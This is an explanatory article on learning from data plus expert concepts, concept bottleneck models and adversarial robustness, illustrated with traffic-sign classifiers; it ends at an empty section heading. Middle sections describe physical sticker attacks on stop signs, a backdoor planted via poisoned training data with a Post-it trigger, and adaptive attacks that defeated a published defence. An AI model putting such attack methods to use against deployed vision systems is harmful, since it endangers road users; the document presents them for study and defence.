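# Learning from Data and Expert Concepts: Robustness to Attack and Alignment with Human Intent

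## What is learning from both data and expert concepts?

Most machine learning models learn from examples alone. People collect inputs, attach the right answer to each, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers. In hybrid learning, people also supply concepts, rules or annotations, which shape the training alongside the data. A concept is a property that people can name and that is relevant to the task, such as "has a curved beak" for a program that identifies birds.

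Learning from both data and expert concepts belongs to a wider family of methods called informed machine learning. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) requires that the knowledge exist beforehand and separately from the data, and that engineers explicitly build it into the learning process. This excludes the know-how that goes into every model, such as how to crop photographs before training. According to the survey, people use these methods when they have too little data, when a model must respect natural laws or security guidelines, or when they want a model they can interpret.

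A traffic-sign classifier makes a convenient example. Its input x is a photograph, which the computer stores as a list of pixel values. Its output f(x) is a list of probabilities, one for each kind of sign, and the most probable kind is the answer. To train it, engineers gather photographs xᵢ with labels yᵢ ("stop", "yield", "speed limit 45") and search for the parameters θ that make the total error smallest:

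minimise over θ: Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here L is the loss, which measures how far the output is from the label. The result is a purely data-driven model, since the formula has no terms for shape, colour or lettering. Any pixel pattern that separates stop signs from the rest will lower the loss, whether it is the octagon, the shade of red, or a kind of street corner that recurs in the training photographs.

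A traffic engineer knows more about a sign than its label. The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), the US federal standard for road signs, describes the stop sign in *STOP and YIELD Signs and Plaques* (2009) as an octagon with a white border and the word STOP in white on red. The yield sign is a triangle, point down, with a wide red border and red lettering on white. Hardly anyone needs an engineer to learn this, though. von Rueden and colleagues distinguish expert knowledge, which a particular group of specialists holds, from world knowledge, which nearly everyone holds. In practice, "expert concepts" covers both, since a doctor's reading of a scan and a driver's idea of a stop sign can be built into a model in the same ways.

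### Where the knowledge enters

The same survey divides the learning pipeline into four components: the training data, the hypothesis set (the models the algorithm can choose from), the learning algorithm, and the final hypothesis it produces. In principle, knowledge can enter at any of them. For concepts like the stop sign, people usually contribute in one of four ways.

They can label intermediate concepts. Each training example then grows from a pair into a triple (x, c, y), where c lists the concept values. With the concepts "octagonal", "red background" and "carries the word STOP", an American stop sign has c = (1, 1, 1) and a yield sign has c = (0, 0, 0). The model splits into two parts, a concept recogniser g that estimates the concepts from the pixels and a task head h that turns them into an answer:

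ŷ = h(g(x))

A concept bottleneck model is one that must derive its whole answer from the concepts it predicts. This approach is laborious because somebody has to choose the concepts and then record their values.

People can also write down how concepts determine the answer. Logic has a standard form for this, A ∧ B ⇒ C, or "if A and B hold, then C holds":

octagonal ∧ red ∧ STOP ⇒ stop sign

Such a rule can serve as the task head itself, so that only the concept recogniser has to be trained. Knowledge then enters the hypothesis set, which, according to *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021), engineers fix by choosing the architecture and settings. Rules are also only as general as the experience of the people who write them. For example, the international convention on road signs recognises a second stop sign, a red circle around an inverted red triangle, which the American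 rule does not cover.

A softer option is to leave the architecture alone and add a penalty to the training objective:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ [ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ V(xᵢ) ]

V measures how badly the model's outputs break a rule, and the number λ sets how much V counts relative to ordinary error. For example, if the rule is "every stop sign is octagonal", the model might give a photograph probability 0.9 of being a stop sign and 0.2 of being octagonal. If the two events were independent, the probability of a non-octagonal stop sign would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. V could be this probability, which training would then reduce.

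A penalty, though, only encourages a model to follow a rule. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from enforcement, because a model can trade a penalty off against other gains, and low penalties in training do not guarantee that it will follow the rule on future inputs. Enforcement requires a separate layer that checks each output while the system runs and repairs or rejects those that break the rule. Even then, the guarantee depends on recognising concepts correctly. For example, a layer that rejects the label "speed limit sign" for an octagon cannot catch the error if the concept recogniser has missed the octagon.

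Finally, people can mark which parts of an input matter. An annotator draws an outline around the sign, and the computer stores it as a mask m, with 1 for each pixel inside the outline and 0 for each pixel outside. One way to use the mask is to penalise the model for sensitivity to the background:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ [ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ ‖(1 − mᵢ) ⊙ ∇ₓL(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)‖² ]

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how much the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly, and the factor (1 − m) keeps only the pixels outside the outline. An outline conveys less knowledge than a rule because the annotator marks where to look but not what to look for.

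### From expert systems to neuro-symbolic models

Symbolic reasoning dominated AI until the 1980s. Its best-known products were expert systems, programs in which engineers wrote down a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. These systems needed no training data, but someone had to write every rule, and a program that receives only pixels cannot use a rule about octagons. Neural networks, which gained ground in the 1990s, could learn from pixels, but there was no obvious way to add a rule to them.

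Attempts to join the two began almost at once. In 1994 Towell and Shavlik's KBANN system turned if-then rules into a neural network and extracted rules from it after training. CILP, which Garcez and Zaverucha built in 1999, combined logic programming with backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Von Rueden and colleagues report that in the 2000s, when support vector machines were the usual tool for classification, researchers looked for ways to put prior knowledge into them. Interest in neural versions revived in the mid-2010s. Researchers now use the term neuro-symbolic for any model that joins a neural network to explicit logical rules. DeepProbLog, for instance, attaches neural networks to a probabilistic logic program and learns tasks such as adding handwritten digits. Marra and colleagues also count as neuro-symbolic those systems in which a large language model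 writes mathematical proofs and a formal proof checker verifies them.

The word "hybrid" has another meaning in process engineering, where a hybrid or grey-box model combines physical equations with a learned part. The standard example in Samadi and Schuppert (2026), *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI*, is a bioreactor, a vessel in which cells grow. The equations for the conservation of mass are fixed, but the cells' growth rate is hard to derive from theory, so engineers learn it from data and insert it into the equations. Weather forecasters have combined physical models with measurements since the 1950s.

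The boundary between grey-box and neuro-symbolic models is not sharp. Samadi and Schuppert show that many grey-box designs can be rewritten as neuro-symbolic models, with the equations serving as the logic. But the two differ considerably in how their terms get meaning and how they can be attacked. The terms in a mass balance are physical quantities with units, and their meaning is fixed before training. A neural network has to learn to link the word "octagonal" to patterns of pixels. It may link the word to the wrong pattern, or an attacker may interfere with the link.

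### The vocabulary of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model err. For example, an attacker adds a perturbation δ to a photograph x of a stop sign, and the model's output f(x + δ) is wrong. The attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "speed limit 45". The attack success rate is the share of eligible inputs on which the attack achieves its goal.

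A norm, written ‖δ‖ₚ, is the usual measure of how slight a change δ is. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single pixel value; with p = 2, it is the Euclidean length of all the changes together; and with p = 0, it is the number of pixels that change. A limit of 8/255 in the p = ∞ norm means that no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is hard for a person to notice. A sticker on a sign, by contrast, changes a small share of the pixels by a large amount.

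The stickers come from a real experiment by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They wanted a pattern of black and white stickers that would look like graffiti and fool a sign classifier from many distances and angles. Their algorithm searched for a pattern that pushed the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer on average over many photographs of the sign. It confined the changes to selected patches of the sign's surface and favoured colours a printer can reproduce. On a real stop sign, the stickers produced the chosen answer in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

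Those figures come from a classifier the researchers had built themselves. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried the sticker method and other published attacks on four commercial car models, this time to hide the sign from the car. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle, two worked every time and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The lower rate seems to be partly because commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so a hiding attack has to work at every moment of the approach.

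An attack depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute directly which pixel changes will raise the loss. Wang and colleagues worked in the black-box setting, without access to the cars' software. They designed the stickers on publicly available models and hoped they would also work on the cars. An adaptive attack takes account of the defence. If the classifier's owner adds a check that the sign has eight sides, an adaptive attacker looks for stickers that fool both the classifier and the check.

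Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, that the field has a history of publishing defences that stronger attacks later broke. In one study they cite, researchers circumvented 13 defences by designing an attack for each. Gradient masking is a common reason that weak defences look strong at first. Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, which shows which small changes raise the loss. Suppose the sign classifier first rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually alters nothing, so the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls. Stickers that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by using an approximate gradient instead.

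Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under a specified attack of a given strength. If a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 sign photographs right, and 400 of them stay right when an attacker may shift each pixel by up to 8/255, its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 40%. Robust accuracy is always provisional, because a better attack can lower it. Certified robustness, by contrast, is a proof that no perturbation below a given size can change the prediction for a given photograph. One way to obtain it is randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of the photograph with random noise added and takes the most frequent answer. Another is formal verification, which applies mathematical proof techniques to the network itself. A certificate for small changes does not cover larger ones, such as a sticker on the sign.

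The most widely used defence is adversarial training. At each step the training program attacks its own model, then trains on the attacked photographs with their correct labels:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), where the maximum runs over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A stop sign still counts as a stop sign even with the worst perturbation the program can find. Vassilev and colleagues list adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three classes of defence that have remained effective. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs and takes a lot of computing.

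Attackers can also interfere before training ends. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants through poisoned training data and later activates with a trigger in the input. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted one in a classifier of American road signs by adding training images with a false label. Their triggers included a yellow Post-it note, and the model classified a stop sign bearing the trigger as a speed limit sign. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point, so a buyer who tested the model on ordinary photographs would not have noticed the backdoor.

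### Intent, specification and labels

The Post-it note example also helps distinguish three things that people easily confuse. Human intent is what the people who specify a system want it to do, including in cases they did not write down. The specification is what they wrote down, which here is the rule about red octagons. The labels are the answers attached to the training examples.

Suppose an attacker uses the method of Gu and colleagues to add a photograph to the training set. It shows an American stop sign with a yellow Post-it over the letter T, and it is labeled "speed limit". The engineer wants the car to stop at this sign, so a model that matches the label is wrong. A task head that strictly applies the written rule is also wrong, because the rule requires a red color, an octagonal shape and the word STOP, and the sign now reads "S OP". The rule is hard to fix. If it required only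 two of the three properties, a red octagonal shop sign would count as a stop sign.

Ordinary accuracy measures how well a model's outputs match labels, and a rule checker tests whether they satisfy a specification. Neither directly compares the outputs with human intent. According to Marra and colleagues, a formal guarantee would extend to intent only if the specification faithfully captured the requirement and the model used the symbols in their specified meaning. The second condition can fail even when every label is right and every rule holds. For example, a driving model might stop for pedestrians because it classifies them as red lights. This kind of failure is called a reasoning shortcut.

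## Why expect expert concepts to help?

A labelled training set usually fits many decision rules, and the labels do not show which one people had in mind. Some of these rules rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people do not use or cannot see. If a model learns such a rule, an attacker can change its answer by altering the pattern without a person noticing any change in the picture. If experts supply the properties that matter, the model should depend less on other patterns, which should leave the attacker less to exploit.

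In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires An Active Teacher*, Ma and Ying (2020) illustrated the problem with artificial images of squares and disks. Every square had a texture and every disk was plain, so shape and texture predicted the label equally well. They trained a neural network on 1,000 of these images, and its accuracy on new images of the same kind rose to about 100%. On textured disks and plain squares, its accuracy fell to about zero. The network had learned to detect texture, which fitted the training data perfectly, but people identify squares by their shape.

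### Patterns that predict well but break easily

The texture in that example is a single pattern that anyone can see, but a photograph may contain many fainter ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical example in which faint patterns that are almost useless individually are together better than anything a person would use.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. Suppose d = 900 and η = 0.1. The sign of a single weak feature then matches the label only 54% of the time. But if a classifier averages all 900, most of the noise cancels. The average has a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1/√900 = 1/30, so the mean is three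 standard deviations on the correct side of zero:

P(correct) = Φ(0.1 ÷ 1/30) = Φ(3) ≈ 99.87%

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Since a classifier that uses x₁ alone is only 95% accurate, training for accuracy will favour the weak features.

Now suppose an attacker shifts every feature by 0.2 against the label. This is small compared with each weak feature's standard deviation of 1, but the shifts all push in the same direction, so averaging does not cancel them. The mean of the average moves from 0.1 to −0.1, and the accuracy falls to Φ(−3) ≈ 0.13%. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.8, or from −1 to −0.8, but keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is still right 95% of the time.

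In the traffic-sign case, x₁ could be "the sign is octagonal", which might mislead 5% of the time because some signs are bent or half hidden. The weak features would be slight regularities in the pixels. A traffic engineer could name the octagon but not the regularities. If the engineer restricted the model to x₁, its accuracy under attack would rise from 0.13% to 95%, and its ordinary accuracy would fall from 99.87% to 95%. In this example, a model can't be robust without losing some ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ has accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack, so one that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate on attacked ones.

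However, Tsipras and colleagues also prove that adversarial training finds x₁ without the engineer, at least when the weak features are slightly more informative than here (η of at least 0.133 for 900 features). Ordinary training then gives a linear classifier with over 99% accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training gives one that scores 95% on both. But adversarial training needs a description of the attack, while the engineer only needs to know what a stop sign looks like.

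A year later, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the same kind of pattern in real photographs. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still correlates after the worst perturbation the attacker may apply:

useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0

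robustly useful: E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0, where the minimum runs over the allowed δ

Non-robust features are useful but fail the second test. To find out whether models can learn from them, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, added a perturbation too slight for a person to notice but enough to make an ordinary classifier classify it as a cat, and labelled the result "cat" in a new training set. To a person, this training set looks mislabelled throughout. They trained a new model on it and tested the model on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

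The new model was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, all images from a class received the same wrong label, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. A model that learned what dogs look like to people would then get the test photographs wrong, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that a model can be both robust and interpretable only if its training explicitly encodes human priors, the assumptions people bring to the task. Expert concepts are one way to encode these priors.

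The relabelling result has held up, but it does not explain every attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They then tested whether attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier also affected four more copies of the network, trained in the same way from different random starting points. With a limit of 3/255 per colour value, about 40% of the successful attacks left the other copies' outputs nearly unchanged. These attacks seem to exploit quirks of one network rather than patterns in the data. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%. Concepts that steer a model away from fragile patterns would therefore address most of the stronger attacks, but they offer no obvious protection against attacks that exploit a network's quirks.

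Superposition is a rival explanation. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if it lets them overlap, and an attacker can then disturb one feature through the others that share its neurons. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) treats this as a serious candidate for the main cause, and notes that no explanation is widely accepted. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the weaker claim that overlap is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that it complements the earlier explanations. Superposition and non-robust features may well be connected. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports an experiment on synthetic data in which adversarial training dropped exactly the non-robust features, which left the network with fewer features to fit in. The cause still matters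 for expert concepts, because if it is overlap, the neurons that represent "octagonal" may be as exposed as any others.

### What a teacher can add

Ma and Ying offer a more general theory of what is missing from the data. They separate three things: a data generator, which determines which inputs occur; a teacher T, usually a person, who labels them; and a student S, the model. The teacher may also answer "uncertain". An adversarial example is then any input on which the teacher is certain and the student disagrees. A student is strongly robust with respect to a teacher if

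S(x) = T(x) for every x on which T is certain

Robustness in this sense is a relation between a student and a teacher, and the definition does not mention the size of a perturbation. It covers stickers on a stop sign, as long as a driver would still be sure what the sign was. A model can therefore pass the usual tests and still not be robust in this sense. Suppose the teacher looks only at x₁, and says A if it is at least 0.5 and B if it is at most −0.5. In the training data, x₁ and x₂ are either both between 0.5 and 1 or both between −1 and −0.5. A student that leaves the widest possible margin between the classes will put its boundary near x₁ + x₂ = 0. No small change to a training point will cross that boundary. But the student labels (0.6, −0.9) as B because the sum is negative, while the teacher is certain it is A.

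More data of the same kind would not correct this. The student needs information about the teacher, which it can either ask for or receive unprompted. Ma and Ying call the second arrangement an active teacher and argue that it may be necessary. In their proof, the teacher labels strings of d bits. It has a secret set of positions, which always includes the first, and labels each string by whether the number of ones in those positions is even or odd. The training data contain only two strings, all zeros and a one followed by zeros. The student may propose any feature and learn roughly how well it correlates with the teacher's labels across all strings. Ma and Ying show that no student can learn every such teacher this way with a number of questions polynomial in d.

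If the teacher reveals that the rule is about odd and even counts, and the student may ask for the labels of individual strings, d + 1 questions are enough to find the secret positions. The student asks about the all-zero string and then about each string with a single one. The label differs from the all-zero string's label exactly when the one is in a secret position. With 100 bits, this takes 101 questions.

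The comparison slightly favors the active teacher because it adds a hint and also changes the kind of question. The impossibility result applies even to students designed for odd-and-even rules, so the hint alone would not have been enough for them. Better questions would not be enough without the hint either, since an arbitrary rule on 100 bits could have an exception at any of 2¹⁰⁰ strings. The theorems are therefore good evidence that a hint can be very valuable, but weaker evidence that robustness requires one.

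In a small experiment by Ma and Ying, two successive hints make a student model first more robust and then more accurate. Each input has 100 values between 0 and 1, and the teacher's label depends only on whether the last value is at least as large as the first. Ordinary linear regression on 2,000 examples gives some weight to all 100 values, so an attacker can flip the answer by slightly changing the 98 irrelevant ones. With a hint that identifies the two relevant values, the student learns the rule −2.01x₁ + 1.98x₁₀₀, and changes to the other 98 have no effect. It still makes mistakes when the two values are nearly equal. For x₁ = 0.90 and x₁₀₀ = 0.91, for example, the formula gives about −0.007 when the right answer is positive. A second hint, that the coefficients are whole numbers, allows the student to round them to −2 and 2, which removes these mistakes.

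Ma and Ying also went back to the squares and disks, this time encoding the hint "use the shape" as a filter that removed fine texture from every image before the network received it. Accuracy on the images with swapped textures was then almost as high as on ordinary ones. But the researchers already knew which pattern was misleading and picked a filter that removed it, so the network did not have to work out from the word "shape" what to ignore.

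### Who makes the claim

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, used similar reasoning when it launched its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme. DARPA (2022) argued that purely data-driven systems lack robustness and transparency, while systems based on symbolic reasoning can be assured but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. A hybrid would ideally have the strengths of both. DARPA hypothesised that several limitations of machine learning result from its inability to incorporate background knowledge, and that hybrid algorithms that can incorporate it will be more robust. DARPA counts a system as trustworthy only if, among other things, the system withstands adversarial perturbations.

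According to DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), the programme has three phases, starting in gaming environments and ending with a live exercise in which a fully autonomous system carries out a surveillance and reconnaissance mission. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory tests what the other teams build.

The research institute SRI leads one of the teams. Its system, TrinityAI ("trustworthy, resilient and interpretable"), combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Work on TrinityAI began in an earlier DARPA programme, according to SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* lists SRI's ANSR funding as $5.4 million and names the new framework TrinityNS. The design follows predictive processing, a theory of the brain. The system maintains a model of its surroundings, predicts what its sensors should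 register, and compares the prediction with what they do register. In principle, this could expose some attacks, since a truck that seemed to turn into a tree between two video frames would contradict the prediction.

SRI promises a lot for this design, including that it "must be impenetrable to adversarial manipulation", which no robustness test could establish. The SRI and DARPA announcements describe goals and plans, but they don't report robust accuracy for any ANSR system or compare one with a purely data-driven model. They show how seriously people take the hypothesis but don't provide evidence of whether it is true.

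### The concept must itself be read from pixels

The main objection to the argument is that real classifiers do not receive the strong feature as an input. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature x₁ is one of the inputs, but a real traffic-sign classifier receives only pixels, and a concept recogniser has to work out from them whether the sign is octagonal. Engineers train the recogniser like any other classifier, on labelled photographs, with "octagonal" and "not octagonal" as the labels. Those labels may have fragile predictors of their own, and training for accuracy will make the recogniser rely on them for the same reason as before.

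The earlier numbers show how bad this could be. Suppose the recogniser detects octagons by averaging 900 weak pixel features, each with a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the concept and a variance of 1. It then identifies the concept correctly 99.87% of the time. The concept matches the label 95% of the time, so if the two kinds of error are independent, the whole model is right about 94.9% of the time. After a shift of 0.2 in each weak feature, the recogniser is right only 0.13% of the time and the whole model about 5.1%. The engineer has lost five percentage points of ordinary accuracy for almost no gain under attack.

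Research on "robust" training sets gives some reason to doubt that concept labels can make a network compute features robustly. Ilyas and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-10 that mostly kept the features used by an adversarially trained model. They reported that ordinary training on this set produced a substantially more robust classifier. Crawford and colleagues found that the benefit was limited to weak attacks. Against attacks of size 3/255, the classifier had a robust accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the original photographs. At 8/255 it had 2.0%, while an adversarially trained model had 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had already reported such a gap and, according to Crawford and colleagues, took it as a sign that robust features are not enough for a robust model. Crawford and colleagues think the classifier had found fragile features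 again, because a feature depends on how the network processes an image as well as on what the training set contains. None of these experiments used expert concepts, but if carefully filtered images cannot make a network compute a feature robustly, concept labels probably cannot either.

Another difficulty is that fragile patterns may be parts of the things people name. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive pieces of a robust feature, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If so, a recogniser for "has whiskers" could respond to the whiskers themselves and still be easy to fool.

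The argument therefore holds only if the recogniser is harder to fool than a classifier that goes straight from pixels to the answer. It may be, because an octagon is a large, simple shape, and perhaps a network can learn to recognise it more reliably than it can learn to tell fifty kinds of sign apart. Engineers can also apply adversarial training to the recogniser, but any robustness might then come from that training rather than from the concepts. A fair test would have to train the purely data-driven model in the same way.

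The task head must also not receive the fragile patterns by another route, such as a direct connection from the pixels or extra information hidden in the concept values. The concepts must be sufficient for the task, or engineers will be under pressure to add such a direct connection to recover the lost accuracy.

Even with a good recogniser, the benefit depends on how the head combines the concepts. Suppose the rule is that a stop sign must be octagonal, be red and carry the word STOP, and an attacker can flip each reading independently with probability 0.3. To make a yield sign pass as a stop sign, the attacker must flip all three readings, which has a probability of 0.3³ = 2.7%. To hide a stop sign, the attacker needs to flip only one, and the probability of flipping at least one is 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%. The rule therefore makes forging a sign much harder, and hiding one much easier, than relying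 on a single concept would. The independence assumption also favours the defender, because the three readings usually come from one network and a single perturbation may well flip them together.

### Can people recognise a robust model by its attacks?

If a recogniser used the patterns that people use, an attacker would have to change something visible to fool it. This suggests that we can easily check a model by attacking it and looking at the result. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model will be robust if the attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. They attribute adversarial examples to a mismatch between human and machine classification. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) later tried to measure this mismatch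 by comparing dimensions.

Their defence builds in an assumption taken from human vision, though it uses no expert concepts. Our eyes constantly make small movements and see most of a scene at low resolution. The defence therefore gives the network four versions of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. It also collects predictions from several of the network's inner layers, since an attack that makes the final layer's prediction wrong often leaves those from earlier layers correct. A procedure called CrossMax combines the predictions so that a very confident prediction from one layer cannot determine the result alone.

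The results looked excellent. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version, with attacks limited to 8/255. They did not use adversarial training. When they optimised an image to fool the model, the changes resembled the target class instead of noise.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) removed most of this robustness with an adaptive attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The larger models behind the 72% were not public, so they trained the defence with the published code. It scored 62% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had used. To check whether the original evaluation could find adversarial examples, they modified the model so that every image was certain to have one nearby. The original attack found one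 only 60% of the time because the noise and CrossMax were masking the gradient.

The remedy was to attack a copy of the model that used a simple average instead of CrossMax, then use the resulting images against the real defence. Together with a longer search, this cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 33%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws of the noise reduced it to 28%, and further standard adjustments brought it to 11%. On CIFAR-100 the final figure was 14%. The tests used only 100 images, so each number is uncertain by a few points, but the drop is far larger. Fort found that a bug in an earlier version of the evaluation allowed perturbations ten times too large, and these are the corrected results.

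Some of the successful perturbations still looked meaningful, such as one that made a cat more like a dog. Zhang and colleagues point out that robust models often have interpretable gradients, but models with interpretable gradients are not necessarily robust. An earlier defence, ME-Net, had failed in the same way. Attacks on a concept recogniser could therefore look like changes to beaks or octagons even if the recogniser is easy to fool.

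## How does a concept bottleneck model work?

In principle, a pixel pattern can affect a concept bottleneck model's answer only by changing the model's prediction of a concept. Around 2009, before the name existed, researchers built such models to recognise faces and animals from named attributes, but neural networks that went straight from pixels to answers soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple way to convert an ordinary network into one of these models.

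Engineers resize one layer of the network to one neuron per concept, then add a term to the training objective that pulls each neuron's output towards the value of its concept. The layers up to and including this one form the concept recogniser g, and the layers after it form the task head, which Koh and colleagues write as f instead of h. The prediction for a photograph x is therefore f(g(x)). People supply concept values only for the training examples. After training, the model estimates them from the photograph.

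### One prediction by hand

Suppose a branch hides two corners of a stop sign. The recogniser gives "octagonal" a value of 0.2, "red background" 0.9 and "carries the word STOP" 0.7. The task head is linear, which means that it multiplies each value by a fixed weight, adds the results and subtracts a constant. If training has produced the weights 3, 2 and 4 and the constant 6, the score is

3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.7 − 6 = −0.8

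The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability. Here σ(−0.8) ≈ 0.31, so the model predicts that this is not a stop sign. The sum also shows the source of the problem, since the octagon concept contributed only 0.6 out of a possible 3.

A person who looks at the photograph can tell that the sign is an octagon and change the first value to 1. The weights stay as they are:

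3 × 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.7 − 6 = 1.6

The probability rises to σ(1.6) ≈ 0.83, and the answer is now correct. A mistaken correction changes the probability just as directly. If the same person also misread the lettering and set the third value to 0, the score would fall to −1.2 and the probability to 0.23.

### Three ways to train it

In independent training, engineers train the two parts separately. The recogniser learns to predict concept values from photographs, and the head learns to predict labels from the true concept values that people recorded. When the model is used, the head receives the recogniser's estimates, which contain errors that were absent from the head's training data.

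Sequential training removes this mismatch by training the recogniser first and then training the head on its estimates. If the recogniser often misses octagons, the head can learn to give the octagon less weight. The disadvantage is that when a person corrects a concept, the head receives a true value after learning only from estimates.

Joint training adjusts both parts at once:

minimise over f, g: Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

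L_Y measures the error in the final answer, L_C measures the error in each concept j, and λ sets how much weight the concept errors get. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches a purely data-driven model, and as λ grows large, the result approaches that of sequential training. Between these extremes, errors in the final answer also change the recogniser. This tends to make the answers more accurate, but it may make a neuron a less faithful representation of its intended concept.

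### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested all three regimes on two tasks. The first was grading the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was identifying which of 200 bird species appeared in each of the 11,788 photographs in CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee column in the table gives the root mean square error, roughly the typical distance from the radiologists' grade, so lower is better.

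| Model | Knee X-rays: error in grade | Birds: accuracy | Birds with swapped backgrounds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 76.0% | 51.8% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 80.1% | 51.8% |
| Purely data-driven model | 0.441 | 82.5% | 37.3% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the purely data-driven one. On the birds, joint training lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and the other two training methods each lowered it by more than 6.

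The last column comes from an experiment more closely related to robustness. Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training set, each species had its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. In the test set, they shuffled the backgrounds. The purely data-driven model's performance fell most because it had learned to use the background. The bottleneck models relied on it less, probably because several species share each concept. Birds with black wings, for instance, appeared against many backgrounds, so no single background predicted black wings well.

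This supports the argument that concepts can steer a model away from misleading patterns. But the bottleneck models still got about half the birds wrong. Their concept error was about 7%, compared with 3% on ordinary photographs, so the recogniser was probably using the background to some extent. Also, nobody chose the new scenes to fool a particular model, as an attacker would. Koh and colleagues say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

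These results are now mainly of historical interest, though later models have not clearly beaten them on the bird dataset. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) retrained a joint bottleneck and got 72.6%, while a newer design, the concept embedding model, reached 76.9%. A strictly sequential model in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) scored 73.75% with all 112 concepts and 72.09% with 16. Saralajew's team used a smaller network than the one that reached 80.1%, so models can be compared fairly only within the same study.

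### What a correction is worth

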